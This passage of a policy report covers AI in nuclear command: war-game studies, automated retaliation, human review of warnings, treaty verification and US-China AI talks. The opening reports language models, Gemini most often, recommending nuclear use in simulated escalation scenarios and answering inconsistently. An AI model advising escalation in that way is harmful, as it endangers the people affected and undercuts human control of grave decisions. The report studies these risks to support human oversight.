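One test is therefore not enough to call a model safe or warlike. A model may even give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation questions, and that 24 per cent produced a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

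The models also picked a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it is not necessarily bias. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers.

### The temptation to automate retaliation

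The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. Once someone switched it on, it monitored for radiation, shock waves and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

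Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs such a system because new weapons leave too little time to respond. An assured response might deter an attack on the leadership and make leaders less anxious to fire on warning. Perimeter also had an advantage over a system that reacts to satellite alarms, because it waited for signs of an actual explosion. If machine learning replaced its fixed rules, its errors would be harder to predict, and replacing the officer with a machine would remove the last chance to notice them.

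Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a leader hands a computer the decision to start a nuclear war. A threat to start one is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Giving up control of the decision might make the threat more convincing, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

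They tested this idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invaders with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, a computer would launch automatically. In both versions, Western intelligence had confirmed the order.

In September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one version of a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed a line. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO crossed the line 12 percentage points higher than those who read the ordinary threat. They also thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read the ordinary threat.

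A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, removed a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 British MPs each read both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. But they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both cases and did not think an accident was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when the threat was automatic, or may have expected backing down to be easier to explain to voters.

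These experiments give only modest support for the idea that automation makes threats work. They also leave out the difficulty a real leader would have in convincing an opponent that the machine is switched on. A bluff would be tempting, and intelligence agencies might be unable to detect it.

A machine that launched nuclear weapons automatically on an alarm would be extremely dangerous if switched on. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, it would have a 3 per cent chance of launching by mistake within 30 days and a 31 per cent chance within a year. Requiring alarms from two systems whose false alarms were unrelated would reduce the yearly risk to about 0.04 per cent. But if 1 per cent of each system's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the other, the yearly risk would be about ten times higher, at 0.4 per cent.

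The war games and surveys don't show what a real leader would do, and none of them tested whether a president would act on a false alarm. The language models and the MPs faced no real consequences for their choices. The MPs were probably the closest to real leaders, and their answers differed from the public's on two of the three main questions.

### What people need in order to refuse

"Human control" can mean anything from a leader personally weighing the evidence to an officer pressing a button when a screen turns red. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have no shared definition of the term. "Human in the loop" usually means that a machine cannot act until a person approves, but states do not agree on that term either. With a "human on the loop", the machine can act unless a person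 stops it.

A person at the final step can prevent a mistaken launch only if they can recognise the mistake. Suppose officers pass on 95 per cent of real alarms. If they have good independent information and reject 99 per cent of false alarms, about 48 per cent of the alarms they pass on are real. If they only read the computer's assessment and reject half of the false alarms, about 2 per cent are real, even though there is still a human in the loop.

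Independent information might be a radar picture that the warning software has not processed, or a telephone call to the radar site. Three advisers who have read the same AI summary provide much less independent information. Agahi links the danger of unchecked AI assessments to the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. It is still unclear how much AI contributed, but in any such case an officer would need other evidence to discover that the target information was wrong.

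Officers also need enough time to use that information, and permission to say no. A commander who expects punishment for delaying a genuine order, but not for passing on a false alarm, will tend to pass alarms on. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes safeguards that nuclear states have developed against similar problems. Codes prove that an order is genuine. Separate systems prevent one fault from affecting the whole force. Some arrangements require more than one person to approve the use of force, or allow subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

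Leaders have good reason to want the codes and separate systems, which protect their own control. They often resist rules that let others refuse a launch order. Such rules limit leaders' power and could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less certain. Governments could reduce that risk by making refusal easiest when the only evidence is an unconfirmed warning, and harder after a confirmed nuclear explosion.

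The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for governments to turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". For a warning centre, this could mean a minimum review time, a second source that uses different software, and a written rule against punishing officers who report doubts in good faith.

### Would fail-safe reviews find the weak points?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. The group says AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave as intended and that engineers can test them adequately. It wants reviewers to examine launch systems and also the intelligence and planning tools that influence leaders.

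This is one of the more practical proposals, because a government can do it alone and benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Reviewers could trace every piece of evidence that would reach a leader and look for shared data, software or suppliers. In the example with two warning systems, reducing shared false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent would help more than cutting either system's separate failures tenfold.

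A review could also approve each program separately and still miss how the programs interact. The Arms Control Association warns that small effects of AI in different places can add up, and that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. Exercises would help, but officers who know they are in an exercise will not feel the same fear as in a real crisis.

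To test whether people can catch a machine's mistakes, reviewers could slip false alarms into those exercises. As with Euratom's camera tool, they would need about 300 tests without a mistake to be confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Ten crews could complete that many in about seven months if each faced one false alarm a week. Reviewers should also simulate some real attacks, because otherwise crews could pass by rejecting every alarm.

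Making a review independent is harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) said that a credible American review needed oversight by Congress and experts from outside the government. Some nuclear-armed states have no legislature that can demand such oversight, and even in the United States most of the findings would have to stay secret. A review also cannot force a president to give up a dangerous procedure.

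A review that takes two years may describe a program that the armed forces have already updated. Governments could bar updates to a reviewed program until the new version has been tested. That would delay improvements, including security fixes, so they would need a quicker procedure for urgent repairs. One speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that the danger may be greatest while people are still learning to use AI. A new program could therefore first run alongside the existing warning system, with its output recorded for reviewers but withheld from the officers who have to decide.

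## Can arms control use the new tools, and can it limit them?

Satellites and AI could help nuclear rivals count each other's missile launchers without sending inspectors, but they cannot tell a warhead from a good decoy. Limits on military AI would be much harder to check than limits on missiles, because a rival cannot see which program a computer is running. So far, governments have done little more than promise to keep humans in control and agree to hold talks.

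### What New START let each side see

New START entered into force in February 2011 and was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. It did not limit warheads in storage or on shorter-range weapons.

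The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a new launcher leaving the factory. Inspectors could also make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to check these declarations.

On some of these visits, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. They did this by counting re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to hide their design, so inspectors counted the bumps under the cover. If the host said one of the objects was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Inspectors did not need to count the warheads on bombers, because the treaty treated each bomber as carrying one, however many it could carry.

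Most of this stopped years before the treaty ended. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. It argued that it could not separate arms control from the war in Ukraine and other Western hostility, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). President Putin's conditions for returning were an end to American support for Ukraine and talks that included France and Britain, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data. Some people were already calling the treaty a "zombie", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

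New START's legal limits ended too on 5 February 2026, along with its ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to check on the other. In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification, and President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But when the treaty expired, the United States was calling for a "modernized" replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

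The years without inspectors provide a rough test of remote monitoring. In January 2025 the US government was highly confident that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits. But its 2024 compliance report said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. American intelligence could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one, even with secret satellites and other sources that most countries lack.

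### Counting from orbit

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, published three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed replacing the treaty's inspections with satellites. They work at Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. They cite SALT II as a precedent, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union still observed it until 1986, checking each other's compliance mainly with satellites and other intelligence.

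The proposal begins with steps that need no new technology. The United States and Russia would recommit to New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would then display their weapons to satellites passing overhead. For example, the United States could choose a Russian silo and give Russia a certain amount of time to open the silo's door.

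| What to count | How a satellite would check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Spot construction, then look inside when the owner opens the door | Whether the object inside is a missile or a dummy |
| Missile submarines | Count them in port and look into open launch tubes | Whether a tube is loaded, unless the image is very sharp |
| Mobile launchers | Read codes painted on them while they are at base | How many are elsewhere |
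| Bombers | Count them by type and read codes on their wings or bodies | Which weapons they would carry |
| Warheads on a missile | Count the re-entry vehicles after the owner uncovers them | Whether each one is a warhead or a decoy |
| Warheads in storage | Watch for traffic in and out | How many are inside |

Silos are the easiest to find. Digging one the size of an American Minuteman silo produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, independent analysts found hundreds of new silos in China within two months. Seeing whether a silo or submarine tube contains a missile is harder. In one 30-centimetre resolution commercial image, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or waterproof seals. The best government satellites can take images about three times as sharp. The owner could also help by lighting the inside of a silo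 or painting the missile a distinctive colour.

AI would be used mainly at air bases and storage sites. At an air base, software would count the aircraft in radar images and classify them by type. When the sky cleared, it would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the code on each bomber. At a storage site, software would compare successive radar images for signs that a vehicle had passed. The site's owner could make traffic easier to detect by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, since a passing truck would disturb either.

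This might extend arms control to weapons that New START left out. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200. Satellites could give some warning if soldiers started moving these weapons to missiles and aircraft, but could not count them inside their bunkers. Morić and Korda suggest starting with short visits to bunkers that are supposed to be empty, where inspectors would not come near a weapon. They accept that a state could still move a few warheads unnoticed.

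#### Would a cheat get caught?

Loading a large missile into a silo takes about 12 hours. Suppose a satellite passes every four hours and cloud spoils half of its images. It would have three chances to see the loading and would miss it one time in eight, if cloud cover on each pass was independent. If a state secretly loaded five missiles on different days, the satellite would miss all five only about once in 33,000 attempts. A radar satellite can see through cloud, but the missiles' owner could still describe the work as maintenance. Analysts would then have to judge whether that much maintenance was believable.

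Remote checks could also be more frequent, since they would disrupt a base less than a visit would. If a country has 400 missiles and puts an extra warhead on 40 of them, ten random checks have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40, and thirty checks have a 96 per cent chance. These figures assume the owner cannot remove the extra warhead before the satellite arrives, so the inspecting side would have to choose the missile and the time at short notice.

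Morić and Korda think such a system could eventually become almost as effective as New START, although it would be less likely to detect cheating at first. Some critics considered New START itself inadequate. In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020), a former intelligence specialist on congressional committees called New START's checks far less effective than those of the original START treaty, and wanted stronger ones to prevent a rapid build-up. Anyone who shares that view is unlikely to accept a system with no inspectors.

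Displaying weapons could also make them easier to attack. Software trained on thousands of confirmed images of Russian launchers at base might recognise them better in a forest, even if their owner hid their codes when they left on patrol, as the proposal allows. Countries could reduce this risk by displaying launchers only briefly, under agreed covers, and by using simple markings instead of detailed images. Silos are less of a problem because rivals already know where they are.

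The proposal also depends on countries agreeing to open their silos. Satellites cannot see into a closed silo, just as they cannot see into the tunnels at Isfahan. But if a country repeatedly refused to open a silo it had agreed to display, its rival would at least have grounds for suspicion.

### Is that object a warhead?

A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would need a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. A detailed radiation measurement would confirm this, but it could also reveal how the warhead works, so the owner would not allow it, and anyone who wants to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons should also object.

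The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provides a precedent for verifying arms control with a measurement that reveals only limited information. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and looked identical from the outside. Plutonium gives off neutrons that can pass through a missile's container, so inspectors measured them from outside to determine which missile it held. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites this as an example of verification by physical measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard.

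The measurement worked because inspectors only had to distinguish between two known missiles, not prove that the warheads were genuine. New START's radiation checks were similarly narrow, testing whether an object that the host called non-nuclear gave off suspicious radiation. Finding none is fairly reassuring if there is no heavy shielding. A positive reading shows that the object contains radioactive material, but not that it is a weapon.

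Scientists have developed several ways to confirm that an object is a warhead. One is to check for a few attributes that a warhead should have, such as plutonium of the right quality and above an agreed mass. The detector sits behind an information barrier, which keeps the full measurement hidden and shows only a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated such a device to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real weapon component. However, a state could pass this test with a lump of plutonium that was not a warhead.

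Inspectors can make a template by measuring one warhead that they trust, perhaps because they chose it at random from a deployed missile, and then compare other objects with it. This method is harder to fool because it can reveal subtler substitutions, but the stored template contains secrets, so someone has to guard it. American officials considered template-matching detectors, among other advanced technologies, for a treaty to follow New START.

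With both methods, inspectors may suspect that a device built by the host shows green for everything, while the host may suspect that a device built by the inspectors secretly stores the measurement. Simple electronics that both sides can take apart are therefore better than a powerful modern computer. Machine learning is also an awkward choice, because neither side could easily establish everything a trained network might do, and the host would have to supply secret data to train it.

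#### A test with almost nothing to hide

A newer approach tries to avoid recording the secret at all. Suppose that neutrons shine through a genuine warhead onto a row of detectors, and that 300 reach one detector and 700 reach another. Before the test, the host secretly loads these detectors with counts of 700 and 300. After a genuine warhead has been in the beam, both show about 1,000:

final count = secret starting count + neutrons that pass through

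An inspector who sees a count of 1,000 at every detector learns that the object matches, but not what it looks like inside. If a dummy lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector instead of 300, that detector's final count is about 1,200. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a difference of 200 would be hard to explain as chance.

The host could try to cheat by preparing starting counts that match the dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use with the trusted warhead and which with the object under test. A set prepared for the dummy then has an even chance of being used with the trusted warhead, which would expose the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of the cheating going undetected would be about 3 per cent.

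Physicists at Princeton tested this principle in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when someone had changed the arrangement. A group at MIT used a different kind of radiation in 2018 to distinguish a stand-in containing uranium from a hoax containing lead. These tests show that the physics works on simple objects, but not that rival governments would agree on the equipment, allow it near a real warhead, or find a warhead that both accept as the standard.

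### Why software is harder to limit than missiles

Limits on AI software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. A military could replace a program within minutes after an inspector leaves, and copying one leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. An AI model with 70 billion numerical settings, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also points out that private companies lead AI development and that AI changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate.

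An agreement between two governments not to use AI to assess missile warnings would be hard to verify. An inspector at a warning centre would have to examine every computer that processed the data, including those in other buildings. A general-purpose model used to summarise supply reports could be switched to radar reports the same day. Even if the inspector found a neural network, it would be difficult to prove what it would do in a crisis. Research on the inner workings of such networks does not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

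A digital fingerprint, like the code that authenticates a safeguards camera's pictures, would show that nobody had altered an approved program, but not that the warning centre was using it. Every security update would also change the fingerprint, and a rival with access to the program could look for ways to attack it.

The kinds of agreement under discussion differ greatly in what they would let a rival see:

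| Agreement | What a rival could observe | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to keep humans in control | Public doctrine and statements, perhaps some exercises | Automate in secret |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Whether a message arrives, and whether a known incident went unreported | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident |
| Exchange of testing methods | The tests and results that the other side chooses to share | Test one program and use another |
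| Ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles | Some test flights, bases and vehicles | Convert a crewed vehicle, or hide what an uncrewed one carries |
| Ban on AI in warning or launch systems | Almost nothing without access to computers and code | Change the program after an inspection |

Technical limits look stronger than pledges, but they are worth little if nobody can check the most important ones. Physical objects that depend on AI, such as uncrewed bombers, are easier to limit because satellites may see them. Exchanges about testing would reveal less about the other side's forces but could still make both sides safer. For example, if American engineers told their Chinese counterparts that a type of sunlight reflection had fooled their warning software, the Chinese engineers could check their own software for the same mistake without showing anyone the code.

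### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement does not cover software that influences the decision, define "control", or provide for verification.

The two countries have since widened their talks. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese account of the meeting added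 that "AI must be kept under human control".

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are voluntary, do not limit anyone's AI and have no means of enforcement, but may make accidental escalation less likely. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models.

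Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is less precise than the 2024 statement because "major" and "involved" can be read in many ways. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

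#### Votes and conferences

Limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems have wider support among UN members as a whole than among those with nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. On 4 December 2026 a UN conference of 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). These countries can apply political pressure, but their call does not bind nuclear-armed states.

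Talks on autonomous weapons in general have run into the same difficulty. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports broad support for a General Assembly resolution. But in November 2026, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome of separate UN talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreed text left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

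The NPT, which five nuclear-armed states have joined, is another possible forum, but a new commitment on AI has little chance there because members cannot jointly restate what they have already accepted. The treaty's review conference, held about every five years, ended on 22 May 2026 without a consensus document. Perry World House notes that the chair had already cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to agree on a final document. The treaty and its safeguards remain in force.

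### Why nuclear-armed states refuse more

Verification requires a government to reveal information about its forces that an enemy might use to attack them. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. The complaint was convenient because Russia wanted leverage over Ukraine, but the fear behind it is hard to dismiss while Western weapons are hitting Russian forces.

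China has a smaller arsenal and has traditionally seen arms control as a way for the superpowers to restrain its growth. The United States was reluctant to extend limits with Russia alone while China was building up. Adding more countries makes a bargain harder. Russia wants France and Britain included, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. Morić and Korda hope that China will become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. If they are right, better American tracking of Chinese missiles would make an agreement less likely by reducing that confidence.

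Governments are also reluctant to limit military AI because they do not yet know which uses will prove valuable. A country that expects to lead in AI has little reason to accept limits early. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". National leaders give up almost nothing by promising not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because they want to control their own weapons anyway. Giving up software that speeds up targeting or warning would be a bigger sacrifice, and a government that did so could not be sure that its rival had done the same.

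Another problem is that states have not agreed on what human control means. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that states have no way to hold each other to account. It suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Countries could not inspect each other's firebreaks, but their engineers might still copy good ideas.

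### The case for a narrower agreement

Perry World House, a research centre, accepts that a Cold War-style treaty is unlikely among three large nuclear powers. It sees more hope in pursuing nuclear risk reduction as part of the wider concern about AI, which has already led Washington and Beijing to hold talks. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies publish some of their standards and testing methods, and governments could cite these in an agreement without revealing a secret programme.

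This is plausible for a general-purpose model that an army buys from a company. It is less plausible for warning software that a defence contractor has trained on secret radar data, but the two governments could still agree on what a good test should include. For example, each could commit to testing warning software on rare false signals as well as ordinary ones, and to having people outside the development team run the tests.

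In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts made more specific proposals, including putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, as The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports. They described an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves the other government minutes to decide whether it is under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

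A hotline would let a government explain that its software had malfunctioned, but an attacker could send the same message, so the other side would need a reason to believe it. The two governments could decide in advance what evidence to provide, such as a technical description of the program and proof that its operators had shut it down. Regular contact would also help, since officials who have discussed minor incidents would have some basis for judging a serious one.

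Narrow agreements can survive bad relations. In November 2025 the United States and Russia were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, although Russia had stopped sending New START notifications more than two years earlier. But launch notifications are easier to verify than AI incident reports would be. Each side's satellites can detect the other's launches, so a government gains little by hiding one. If a program malfunctioned inside a Chinese or American command centre and caused no visible damage, the other side might never know.
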